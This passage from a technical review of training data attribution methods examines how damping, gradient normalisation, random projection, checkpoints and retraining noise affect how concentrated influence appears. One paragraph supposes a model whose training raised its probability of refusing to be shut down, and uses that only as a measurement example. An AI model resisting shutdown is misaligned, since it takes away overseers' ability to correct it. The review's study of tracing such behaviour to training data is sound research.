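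Wrong directions are harder to fix than wrong eigenvalues. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues, and concludes that for large models its error is much smaller than that of an older iterative method. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the right directions. Hong and colleagues found that its directions overlapped less with the true ones in deeper networks, so the bound may be too optimistic for large models.

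One way around this is to correct EK-FAC's estimate repeatedly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ASTRA. ASTRA starts with EK-FAC's estimate of the inverse matrix times the query gradient. It multiplies this estimate by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated from batches of data, and compares the result with the query gradient. It then uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction, and repeats the process. In the thousand-document example, one such correction to the estimate from the matrix without off-diagonal entries raises the ten documents' share from 50.5% to 100%, and later corrections keep it within a percentage point of 100%.

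ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while the same iterative method needed thousands without EK-FAC. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all tests, which ranged from small regression networks to GPT-2. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

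The results show that EK-FAC's errors are large enough to spoil predictions about retraining. But neither study measured concentration, so they don't show whether correcting those errors makes influence look more concentrated or more diffuse. Hong and colleagues also used tiny networks and truncated all directions with curvature below 0.0001 without testing other thresholds.

### How damping changes the distribution

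Methods such as ASTRA compute a better inverse, but it is the inverse of the damped matrix, so the effect of damping remains. With damping of 0.1, the exact matrix in the example gives the ten documents 10.7% of the influence, compared with 10% when the off-diagonal entries are missing. Two methods that use the same damping can therefore agree closely while both are far from the undamped answer.

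Damping multiplies each direction's contribution to the influence score by c/(c + λ), where c is the direction's curvature. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. A direction with average curvature then keeps 91% of its contribution, a direction a hundred times flatter keeps 9%, and one a thousand times flatter keeps 1%. In the example, this rule would give the ten documents 18% with the exact matrix and 16% without the off-diagonal entries. The top-1% shares of 12% to 52% that Grosse and colleagues report all depend on this setting.

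The flat directions that damping suppresses contain useful information. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the scores on two image datasets to directions above various levels of curvature. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the high-curvature directions, and it continued to rise as the calculation converged in progressively flatter ones.

Some damping is nevertheless justified, because real training stops before the parameters settle along flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of reweighting a document throughout a training run if the run is long enough. In a shorter run, the parameters have less time to move along flat directions. For a quadratic loss, T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η have roughly the same effect as damping of 1/(ηT). If the model in the example trained for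 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the equivalent damping would be 0.1. The ten documents would then really have about 10% of the influence, and the undamped figure of 100% would be misleading.

Damping also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated curvature. If K-FAC estimates a curvature of 0.01 as 0.0001, the undamped contribution is a hundred times too large. With damping of 0.1, the same error inflates the contribution by only 10%. In the reversed example, damping lowers the false share from 50.5% to 1.1%, close to the correct 1%.

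Accuracy tends to be best at an intermediate value of the damping term λ. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied λ for several methods and found that the LDS often rose with λ and then fell. For one form of influence function, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models, so a value that worked in one paper may be wrong for another model.

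Damping often makes influence look more diffuse, but it can also make it look more concentrated. As the damping term λ grows, the ranking and the shares approach those of the gradient dot product, which gives more weight to documents with long gradients. Suppose ten of 1,000 documents have gradients of length 100 along one axis, the other 990 have gradients of length 1 along a second axis, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). The ten long gradients give their axis a curvature of 100, which cancels their extra length. Without damping, the ten documents account for 1% of the influence. Their share rises to 9% with damping of 10, and to 50% with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

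Damping can also enter a calculation without appearing in its settings. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping the older iterative method after J steps of size α adds damping of about 1/(αJ). If a researcher sets λ to nearly zero but stops after 100 steps of size 0.1, the effective damping is about 0.1. Methods that avoid the Hessian may also include damping. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling parameters near the trained ones, and the setting that controls how close the samples stay is equivalent to damping, to leading order.

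### What the absolute size of the scores shows

Grosse and colleagues also give an argument for diffuse origins that does not use top-shares. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the response by 1 nat (a unit of information), making the response about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare in their largest model, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a score above 1. The responses contained far more than one nat of information, so they inferred that many sequences had contributed to each response.

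The inference depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose training raised a response's log-probability by 50 nats and no sequence has a score above 0.1. If the scores are accurate and add up, at least 500 sequences must have contributed. In the thousand-document example, however, damping of 0.1 cuts the scores of the ten contributors from 100 to about 10. If damping also shrank the largest scores in a language model tenfold, the minimum would be 50 sequences, and if it shrank them a hundredfold, the minimum would be five.

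Damping shrinks each direction's contribution to a score, but a score that was near zero because contributions of opposite sign cancelled can grow. With the exact matrix and damping of 0.1, the score of each of the 990 documents rises from 0 to 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by one correction factor would therefore not recover the undamped distribution.

The scores also omit influence through the attention layers and embeddings, which Grosse and colleagues treated as fixed. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. A sequence that affected the response mainly through attention would score too low.

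Even if the scores are accurate, the argument covers the whole response, and many of its nats come from ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which a model learns from large numbers of documents whatever the response says. The part a researcher wants to explain may be much smaller. If training raised the probability of refusing to be shut down from 1% to 50%, that decision would account for only 3.9 nats. A few influential documents could explain that increase, even if thousands of others contributed to the wording. A query that measures the difference in log-probability between refusing and consenting, with similar wording for both, would test the decision more directly.

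Comparing absolute scores across models has the same difficulty. For a query about trading harmlessness for helpfulness, a highly influential sequence scored 0.681 on the 810-million-parameter model, while the top sequence scored 0.126 on the 52-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have drawn on more documents, but some of the difference could come from the method, because damping depends on each layer's eigenvalues and the team split the larger model's matrices into additional blocks to save memory.

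### Why the validation does not confirm the scale

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* To compute it for the removal of document z, one starts from the trained parameters θₛ and finds the parameters θ that minimise

(average change in the model's predictions) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) |θ − θₛ|²

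The first term uses a Bregman divergence to penalise changes in the model's predictions on its training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z, as if the model were forgetting it. The last keeps the parameters close to their starting values, and its λ is the damping constant. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes λ as controlling how far the parameters may move.

Bae and colleagues proposed this target because influence functions often failed to match retraining. They traced the mismatch to five causes. Three accounted for most of it: retraining usually starts from random parameters instead of the trained ones, damping holds the parameters in place, and training stops before most models converge. The other two, the linear approximation and the inexact inverse, mattered much less.

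The new target includes the first three causes, so they no longer affect the comparison. On five networks trained on handwritten digits, influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the Bregman target, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the effects of retraining from the original starting point. Some of the mismatch with retraining could be noise, since removing a single image has a tiny effect. Bae and colleagues argue that the target is still useful, because retraining a partly trained model mixes the effect of removing a document with the effect of training for longer. They also found that the target can identify mislabelled examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining as the reference for the influence of groups of documents.

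The target is a circular test of the scale of influence, because the solution to its linearised objective is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton score, with the same λ. Agreement between the target and the computed scores is evidence that EK-FAC inverts the damped matrix well and that the linear approximation holds, but not that λ has the right value. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces the errors from inversion and linearisation but widens the gap between the target and ordinary retraining. Scores can therefore correlate highly with the target and still be much too small.

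Grosse and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which does not change if every score is ten times too small or has the same constant added to it. They computed it on small networks and on the model with 810 million parameters, but not on the two larger models used for the top-shares and the absolute scores. They acknowledge that they did not test how well the Bregman target captures the training effects they ultimately care about.

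### Recomputing with other damping and a better inverse

A researcher who finds diffuse influence can test the result by recomputing the scores at several damping values, for example 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer. With EK-FAC this takes fairly little compute, because the eigenvectors and eigenvalues stay the same and only the damping value changes. Each new value produces another modified query gradient, which takes about as much compute as an extra query. Grosse and colleagues compressed these gradients enough to hold hundreds in memory and compare them all with each training gradient in a single pass.

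The researcher should then repeat the sweep with a better inverse, such as ASTRA's. In the thousand-document example, the share of the ten documents changes as follows:

| Damping | Query (1, 1), exact matrix | Query (1, 1), off-diagonal entries dropped | Query (1, 0.01), exact matrix | Query (1, 0.01), curvature underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.5% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 48% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
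| 0.01 | 50.5% | 34% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At damping of 1, all four versions look diffuse. As damping falls, the share rises in three of the four columns, including the last, where the concentration is false, so a rising share does not by itself show that heavy damping hid a concentrated cause. The better inverse separates the two cases by making the rise steeper for the query (1, 1) and removing it for (1, 0.01).

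Lower damping also amplifies noise along flat directions, so the researcher should calculate the noise-corrected top-share from two sets of scores at each damping value. The top documents may also change with damping, in which case a steady top-share does not mean that the method has found a stable set of sources.

When the share depends strongly on damping, the length of training gives a rough idea of which values are plausible, through the formula 1/(ηT). The formula is less exact for optimisers such as Adam and for changing learning rates. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead compute a ratio from the query gradients and the curvature matrix, and choose the damping at which its average over test examples is about 0.5. This requires no retraining and gave an LDS close to the best in many of their tests. But they designed the procedure to improve the LDS, which in the example is perfect at every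 damping value. The procedure is therefore better for choosing the centre of a sweep over damping values than for replacing the sweep.

Researchers can calibrate the damping directly by retraining if the model is small enough. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) computes influence in a toy model at several damping values and also retrains the model leaving out one data point at a time. A comparison meant to check how concentrated influence is should use the size of the effects as well as their ranking, because damping can change the sizes without changing the ranking.

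If the top-share hardly changes in either sweep, damping and the inverse are unlikely to have produced the diffuse result. It could still come from the Gauss-Newton approximation, which EK-FAC and ASTRA both use, or from leaving layers out of the calculation.

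## Checking gradient-similarity scores for effects of length, projection and checkpoint

Gradient-similarity methods leave out the Hessian, so they have no damping to vary. In a typical pipeline, *Influcoder* (2026) takes gradients only for a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter), compresses them with a random projection and scores each document by the cosine between its gradient and the query's. Dividing by gradient length, compressing the gradients and using a single checkpoint can each change how concentrated the influence appears.

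### Gradient length

A document whose gradient is ten times as long gets a dot product ten times as large at the same angle to the query gradient. Suppose 1,000,000 documents contribute equally to a query, but their scores have a log-normal error with a log standard deviation of 2. About one document in six then scores more than 7.4 times the median. The top 1% appear to hold Φ(2 − 2.33), or 37%, of the attribution mass, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effective number of contributors falls from 1,000,000 to about 18,000. Scoring the documents twice does not remove an error that comes from gradient length.

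Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, documented this problem for influence functions. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The lists had 50,000 places, but only 4,869 different images filled them. The model fitted many of these images badly, giving the correct label an average probability of 0.511. RelatIF corrects for this by dividing each score by the distance that extra weight on the document would move the parameters:

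relative influence(z) = (g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z) / |H⁻¹ · g_z|

With this correction, 26,430 different images appeared in the lists, and the average probability rose to 0.928. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that, under heavy damping, RelatIF ranks documents much as the gradient cosine does.

The outliers did affect the model, however. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked image for each of 100 test images. Removing the images that ordinary influence functions ranked first changed the model roughly ten times as much as removing RelatIF's choices. RelatIF selects examples specific to one prediction, which helps explain that prediction to a user, but a document that affects every prediction still influences each of them.

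Short gradients cause the opposite problem. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as airplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images caused the behaviour. None of the four standard methods they tried consistently ranked the zeros in the top five, and influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs.

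The networks had learned the zeros so well that the training loss on them was often several orders of magnitude smaller than on the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting drop in scores a low-loss penalty. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of a prediction contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a confidently learned example can score 500 times lower than an uncertain one. Their remedy, renormalisation, scales every gradient to length 1. It made all four methods better at finding the zeros, by a factor of up to 25 on the paper's accuracy measure.

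A quick test for length effects is to ignore the query and compute the share of total gradient length that comes from the documents with the longest gradients. If the top 1% of documents account for 37% of the total gradient length, and the top 1% of dot products account for about the same share of their total, the concentration probably has little to do with the query. Another test is to count the different documents in the top lists of many unrelated queries, as Barshan and colleagues did.

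### What normalising removes

In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that gradient length still matters for influence, even though existing methods often overemphasise it. Removing length can make a score understate an outlier's influence. Suppose a model fits one number to 100 data points by least squares, so the best fit is their mean. If 99 points are 0 and one is 100, the mean is 1. Deleting the outlier moves the mean by 1, while deleting any other point moves it by about 0.01, so the outlier has half of the total influence. Its gradient is 99 times as long as each of the others, so the dot product gives it the correct share. But every cosine is 1 or −1, so cosine similarity gives the outlier only 1% of the total.

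Using the cosine also limits how concentrated attribution can look in a large corpus, because no document can score above 1. If the absolute cosine averages 0.01 across 1,000,000 documents, the total attribution mass is about 10,000. Ten documents whose gradients point in exactly the same direction as the query's would then hold only 0.1% of it.

Normalising can nevertheless improve predictions about training. Hammoudeh and Lowd deleted the top-ranked photographs for a test image, retrained, and counted how often the new models misclassified that image. Renormalised rankings did at least as well as the original ones at every deletion size. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduces the TrackStar method, reports that scaling gradients to length 1 was key both to finding documents that state a fact and to the tail-patch score, which measures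 how much one extra training step on the retrieved documents raises the probability of the answer. But both tests depend only on which training examples rank highest, not on their share of the total.

A cosine over the whole model can also depend mostly on a few layers. In one image classifier, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. A cause that acted through other layers would have little effect on the cosine. Normalising each layer separately avoids this problem and usually gave the best rankings in their deletion tests.

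Document length also affects the score. Suppose the same ten tokens state the fact that a query tests in one document of 20 tokens and another of 2,000. Training usually weights every token equally, so the ten tokens should matter about as much in either document. But if the researcher averages the loss over each document, the dot product is 100 times smaller for the long document. The cosine is only ten times smaller, assuming that all tokens have gradients of equal norm in unrelated directions.

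This dilution can hide a known source almost completely. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value. In one test, the training data included 50 documents for each of 50 functions, along with distractors that looked like the queries. The gradient dot product placed only 1% of the correct documents in the top 50. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and removing the factor 1 − p from the gradients instead raised it to 35%. Making both changes raised it to 100%.

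Both changes help find a source, but selecting the highest-scoring tokens distorts the top-share. In an irrelevant document of 500 tokens with random scores, the ten highest average about 2.4 standard deviations above zero. Every irrelevant document therefore gets a positive score, and over a large corpus these scores add up to a diffuse background. Removing the factor 1 − p avoids this problem, and Yu and colleagues found that it also improved predictions of retraining effects on a separate fact-tracing benchmark for every method they tried.

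A researcher should therefore report the top-share with and without normalisation. If the dot products look concentrated and the cosines look diffuse, the researcher can test whether the documents with the longest gradients affect the model's output on the query by retraining without them.

### Random projection

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 documents are relevant to the query, each with a true cosine of 0.3, and the rest have a true cosine of zero. A random projection to k = 256 dimensions adds an error to each cosine with a standard deviation of about 1/√k, or 0.0625, and an average absolute value of 0.05. The absolute scores of the irrelevant documents then sum to about 50,000, while those of the relevant documents sum to about 30, or 0.06% of the total. At k = 65,536, the irrelevant documents' scores sum to about 3,100, and the relevant documents' share rises to about 1%. For that share to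 reach half, k would have to be about 700 million.

Projection affects the ranking far less than it affects the share. Even at k = 256, the contributors would fill nearly 80 of the first 100 places, but the top 100 documents' share would be about 0.06%, hardly above the 0.05% that noise alone would give.

The two-set correction works here only if k is large enough, because the true signed sum of the scores is only 30, and the estimate of it has a standard error of about 62 at k = 256 and about 4 at k = 65,536. A more reliable check is to recompute the cosines without projection for the top thousand documents and for a random sample of the rest. The sample is used to estimate the mass outside the top thousand without projection error, and the check requires full gradients for only a few thousand documents.

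TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, projects every gradient, corrects for curvature using the inverse of an approximate Hessian computed from the projected gradients, and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.271, compared with 0.056 for TracIn with the same number of models. As the projection dimension k grew, the LDS rose and then fell, perhaps because a smaller projection also acts as regularisation. The best k increased with the number of models averaged.

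TRAK's projection also shrinks the scores of the real contributors, which a plain projection does not. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models with fewer parameters than training examples. When the gradients of a model with d parameters are projected to k dimensions, the influence of a training example on an identical query shrinks in proportion to k/d, while the scores of unrelated examples shrink only in proportion to √(k/d). If k is 1% of d, the real contributor's score falls to about 1% of its original value and the scores of unrelated examples fall to about 10%, so the ratio between them falls tenfold.

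In a simulation with 200 parameters, the researchers calculated the ratio of a low score among the contributors (the 5th percentile) to a high score among unrelated examples (the 95th). The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 when k was three quarters of d, 0.89 at a quarter and 0.42 at a tenth. Very large influences can still stand out if k is big enough. But language models have far more parameters than training documents, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

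### Low-rank storage

The main reason for using a small k is to save storage. An existing method, LoGRA, projects each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores that matrix as the product of much thinner ones, which at rank 1 are just two lists of numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety to training data, uses the rank-1 format to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

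The savings make room for a larger projection. Li and colleagues compared the options on GPT-2:

| Method | Stored gradients | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, larger projection | 575 GiB | 0.06 |
| LoGRA, larger projection | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 144 GiB | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 17 GiB | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC, no stored gradients | none | 0.39 |

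EK-FAC was the most accurate method but took 20 hours to answer a set of queries that the others answered in under five minutes. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of storage, a larger projection improved the LDS more than a higher rank did. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF nearly matched LoGRA's tail-patch score with a twentieth of the storage, and reached 1.8 times that score with less than half the storage.

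None of these results measures concentration, and the rank-1 format could make it look higher or lower than it is. Each token contributes a rank-1 piece to a layer's gradient, so the compression keeps almost all of a gradient that comes mostly from one token, but only one piece of a gradient made of ten equal and unrelated pieces. The format therefore exaggerates the real source's share if its documents each have one decisive token, and reduces it if their influence comes from many tokens. Recomputing the scores of a sample of documents at a higher rank would reveal either error.

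### Checkpoints

The low-loss penalty is worst at the end of training, when the model has already learned the documents that taught it the behaviour. Suppose a group of 100 documents and a group of 10,000 each contribute half of the total influence, so that a document in the small group has 100 times the influence of one in the large group. Early in training, the factor 1 − p is 0.9 for all of them, and the dot products correctly attribute 50% of the influence to the 100 documents. By the end, the factor is 0.001 for the 100 documents and 0.5 for the others, so the dot products attribute only 0.2% to the 100 documents.

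TracIn's sum over checkpoints partly solves this:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ · (g_q,ₜ · g_z,ₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t, and the gradients come from the model at that checkpoint. Including early checkpoints matters more than the total number. If the learning rate is constant, adding the early checkpoint to the final one raises the 100 documents' share from 0.2% to 39%. With one early checkpoint and nine late ones, the share is only 14%, and if every checkpoint comes after the model has learned the documents, it stays at 0.2%.

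In the experiment with handwritten zeros, the two versions of TracIn that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested were much better at finding the zeros than the methods that used only the final model, but they still did poorly. The best method combined both remedies by summing cosine similarities over checkpoints.

The original version of TracIn credits a document only at the training steps that used it, which can make influence look more concentrated than it is. Two identical documents can get very different scores if one is in an early batch and the other in a late one. During the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. The version with checkpoints scores every document at every checkpoint, so its scores don't depend on batch order in this way.

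TracIn also counts an early effect in full even if later training erased it, which can exaggerate the influence of documents that mattered only briefly. MAGIC, the method from the Wikipedia study, avoids this by computing a metagradient, the derivative of the query taken through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model. A researcher without that much compute can plot the top-share at each checkpoint instead. If the share starts high and then falls along with the loss on the top documents, this suggests that the model has learned a concentrated source.

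### The component that gradients share

Documents on unrelated subjects can still have similar gradients, for example because they all train the model on common words. If this similarity adds 0.02 to the cosine of each of 1,000,000 documents, it adds 20,000 to the attribution mass. In the earlier example, the 100 contributors would then hold 0.16% of the mass even without projection error.

Centring subtracts the average document gradient from every document's gradient, which removes the part they share. For dot products, this is the same as subtracting the average score. Centred scores sum to zero, so a few positive contributors can account for all of the positive mass but at most half of the absolute mass. The share of positive mass is therefore better to report after centring.

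Centring shows which documents raised the query more than the average document did, rather than which documents raised it at all. If every document does raise the query a little, subtracting the average hides a diffuse origin. But normalisation can also produce a shared component. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients sum to zero, and so do their dot products with any query's gradient. The cosines may not sum to zero, because dividing by length gives short gradients more weight. In the example with the mean of 100 points, 99 of the cosines are identical even though the dot products sum to zero.

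The size of the shared component varies, so it is worth measuring. One way is to compute the cosines between many randomly paired texts, which *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) uses as a baseline for comparison with texts that have the same meaning. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found almost no shared component in the gradients of question-answering examples. Pairs of datasets that shared neither the task nor the answer format had an average cosine of −0.001. These measurements used only the gradients of the answers and left out the embedding layers, where common words might matter more. Scores that use activations instead of gradients can have a much larger shared component. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between clusters of a small language model's activations from 0.362 to 0.002.

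Answer format mattered far more in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Datasets on different tasks with the same kind of answer, such as a choice between four letters, had a cosine of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same questions in different formats had a cosine near zero. Multiple-choice documents could therefore all get similar scores for a multiple-choice query, whatever their subjects. Subtracting the average for each format would remove this effect, but subtracting the average over the whole corpus would not. Some of the effect may be real influence, since training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark results.

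Subtracting an average over queries tends to make influence look more diffuse, while subtracting an average over documents removes a flat background and tends to make influence look more concentrated. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 30,000 music clips against 480 generated pieces and subtracted each clip's average score over all the pieces. This lowers the scores of clips that rank highly for almost every piece. They also retrained their models without the clips that had the highest averages, and the results suggest that these clips do affect the models' output in general.

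| Choice | Usual direction of bias | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Toward concentrated, if a few documents have very long gradients | Top-share of gradient lengths; overlap between the top lists of unrelated queries |
| Cosine | Toward diffuse, if influential documents have long gradients | Comparison with dot products; retraining without the longest gradients |
| Averaging over tokens | Toward diffuse, if a few tokens in long documents matter | Scores for individual tokens |
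| Random projection | Toward diffuse | Unprojected scores for the top documents and a random sample |
| Rank-1 storage | Either | Higher-rank scores for a sample |
| Final checkpoint only | Toward diffuse, if the model has learned the source well | Top-share at earlier checkpoints; gradients without the factor 1 − p |
| No centring | Toward diffuse | Average cosine of random pairs, overall and within each format |

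## Checking whether leave-one-out retraining has enough runs

Leave-one-out retraining needs no Hessian, gradients or projection, so researchers usually treat it as ground truth for judging other methods. But its results vary with the random seed, so the difference between a run with a document and a run without it is partly the document's effect and partly chance. With too few runs, nearly all of the measured difference is chance, and the results look diffuse whatever the true origins are.

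### How many runs one document takes

Say that removing a document lowers the query by 0.01 on average, and that the query varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher trains R models with the document and R without it, all with different seeds. The standard error of the estimated effect is

standard error = 0.3 × √(2/R)

With five runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.19, or nineteen times the effect of 0.01. It takes 7,200 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to 0.005, which puts the effect two standard errors from zero. Even then, the estimate would fall short of two standard errors half of the time, because it is as likely to come out below 0.01 as above. For the estimate to exceed two standard errors 80% of the time takes about 14,500 runs of each kind. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the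 effect, so an effect of 0.1 would take a hundredth as many.

A study of many documents can compare them all with the same full-data runs. This nearly halves the number of runs, but any error in that baseline shifts every score by the same amount. With five baseline runs, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.13. A shift that large would give 1,000 irrelevant documents a combined influence of about 130, spread evenly among them, which would look like a very diffuse origin. Scoring the documents twice removes this error only if each set of scores has its own baseline. Training more baseline models also reduces the error. For 1,000 documents with five runs each, using 500 baseline runs adds only a tenth to the total and cuts the shift's standard deviation to about 0.013.

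### Sharing seeds

The researcher can also give each run without the document the same initial weights and data order as a run with it. Much of the chance variation then affects both runs equally and cancels. If the paired results have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed falls from 7,200 to 7,200 × (1 − r):

| Correlation between paired runs | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed |
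|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 7,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 720 |
| 0.99 | 0.042 | 72 |
| 0.999 | 0.013 | 8 |

The correlation can be much lower than the researcher intended. Removing a document may move every later document up one place, so the batches no longer match. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can differ between the two runs, and so can the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Training can also amplify a tiny initial difference until the paired models are no more alike than two unrelated ones.

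Sharing seeds cannot remove variation in the effect itself. If a document raises the measurement on the query by 0.50 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.48 in the others, its average effect is 0.01, but separating that from zero takes about 9,600 pairs even if all other variation cancels. A perfectly matched pair gives the exact effect for one seed, not the average over seeds. A pilot of about twenty pairs gives a rough standard deviation for the differences, which reflects all of these problems.

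Li and colleagues took most of these precautions when they tested LoRIF, their compressed influence-function method, against leave-one-out retraining. They picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and batches, and removing a sequence left a gap in its batch instead of shifting the later sequences. The researchers also turned dropout off and used deterministic algorithms.

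Averaged over 487 queries, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA, the method it compresses (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals do not overlap, but they come from resampling the queries and so leave out the uncertainty from using only 50 seeds and 50 removed sequences. The predicted effects also came from the same 50 full-data models as the measured effects, so some of the agreement may be specific to those runs.

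A correlation of about 0.4 could mean that the scores are inaccurate or that noise remains after averaging over 50 seeds. Correlating the average effects from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would help separate these explanations. If that correlation were 0.25, for example, the averages over all 50 seeds would have a reliability of 0.4, and even perfect scores could reach a correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63.

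The design is better for comparing methods than for finding a concentrated cause. If ten of the 1,024 sequences caused a behaviour, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

### Early evidence that noise dominates

Earlier comparisons with leave-one-out retraining used fewer runs and gave discouraging results. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They used ten seeds for the full data and ten for each version with one image removed, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run, for 50 models per condition. They then tested whether each training image's influence on each test image differed from zero.

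When the initial weights varied between seeds, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When only the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. Larger models had higher p-values. On the digits, with only the batches varying, adding a third layer to the network raised the average from 0.025 to 0.370, and a vision transformer reached 0.786. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often obscures the influence of a single image. They advised trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test images whose relationship is stable across runs.

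The p-values probably exaggerate the problem. If no image had any influence, a valid test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test overstated the noise. This is likely because models with and without an image started from the same initial weights, but the variance formula compared every model in one group with every model in the other, so it included variation that pairing would have cancelled.

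Scores can also vary less between runs than the effects they estimate. When the initial weights varied in the digits experiment, gradient cosines had an average p-value of 0.003, versus 0.331 for retraining, and the researchers called the cosines overconfident. A component shared by all gradients could produce this pattern, because it would keep the cosines away from zero in every run. Getting the same scores from a second seed is therefore not enough to show that they are right.

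For the software library and benchmark *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 logistic regression models, each leaving out a different one of 5,000 handwritten digits, and then did the same with a small neural network. Every attribution method they tested predicted the effects of these removals better than chance for logistic regression, but none worked well for the neural network. They link this failure to the known fragility of influence functions on complicated models, but they retrained only one network per image, so noise could have hidden even accurate predictions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports a similar drop in the linear datamodeling score (LDS) when the retrained models omit only one data point, and suggests that the true effect of a single removal is hard to measure.

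Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this explanation by adding seeds. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, left out one example at a time, and predicted the results by differentiating through the training run. On single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%, even though the runs with and without an example shared no seeds. The predictions were good, but single runs were too noisy to confirm them.

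### Influence as a change in the distribution of models

Averaging over seeds recovers the mean effect, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the mean is only part of a document's influence. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. A document's influence is then the difference between the distributions of query outcomes with and without the document. This difference can be a change in the mean, which is the true influence used so far, or a change in the variance. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. *f-INE* (2025) similarly measures influence by how easily a statistical test can tell two such distributions apart.

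A document with no average effect can still matter a lot under the wider definition. Suppose a document raises the query by 1 in half of the runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half, on top of the usual standard deviation of 0.3. Its true influence is zero, so more runs would not reveal an average effect. But removing it cuts the variance from 1.09 to 0.09, and ten runs with the document and ten without would usually be enough to detect that. A researcher who wants to explain one released model may care about such a document because it could have determined how that run turned out.

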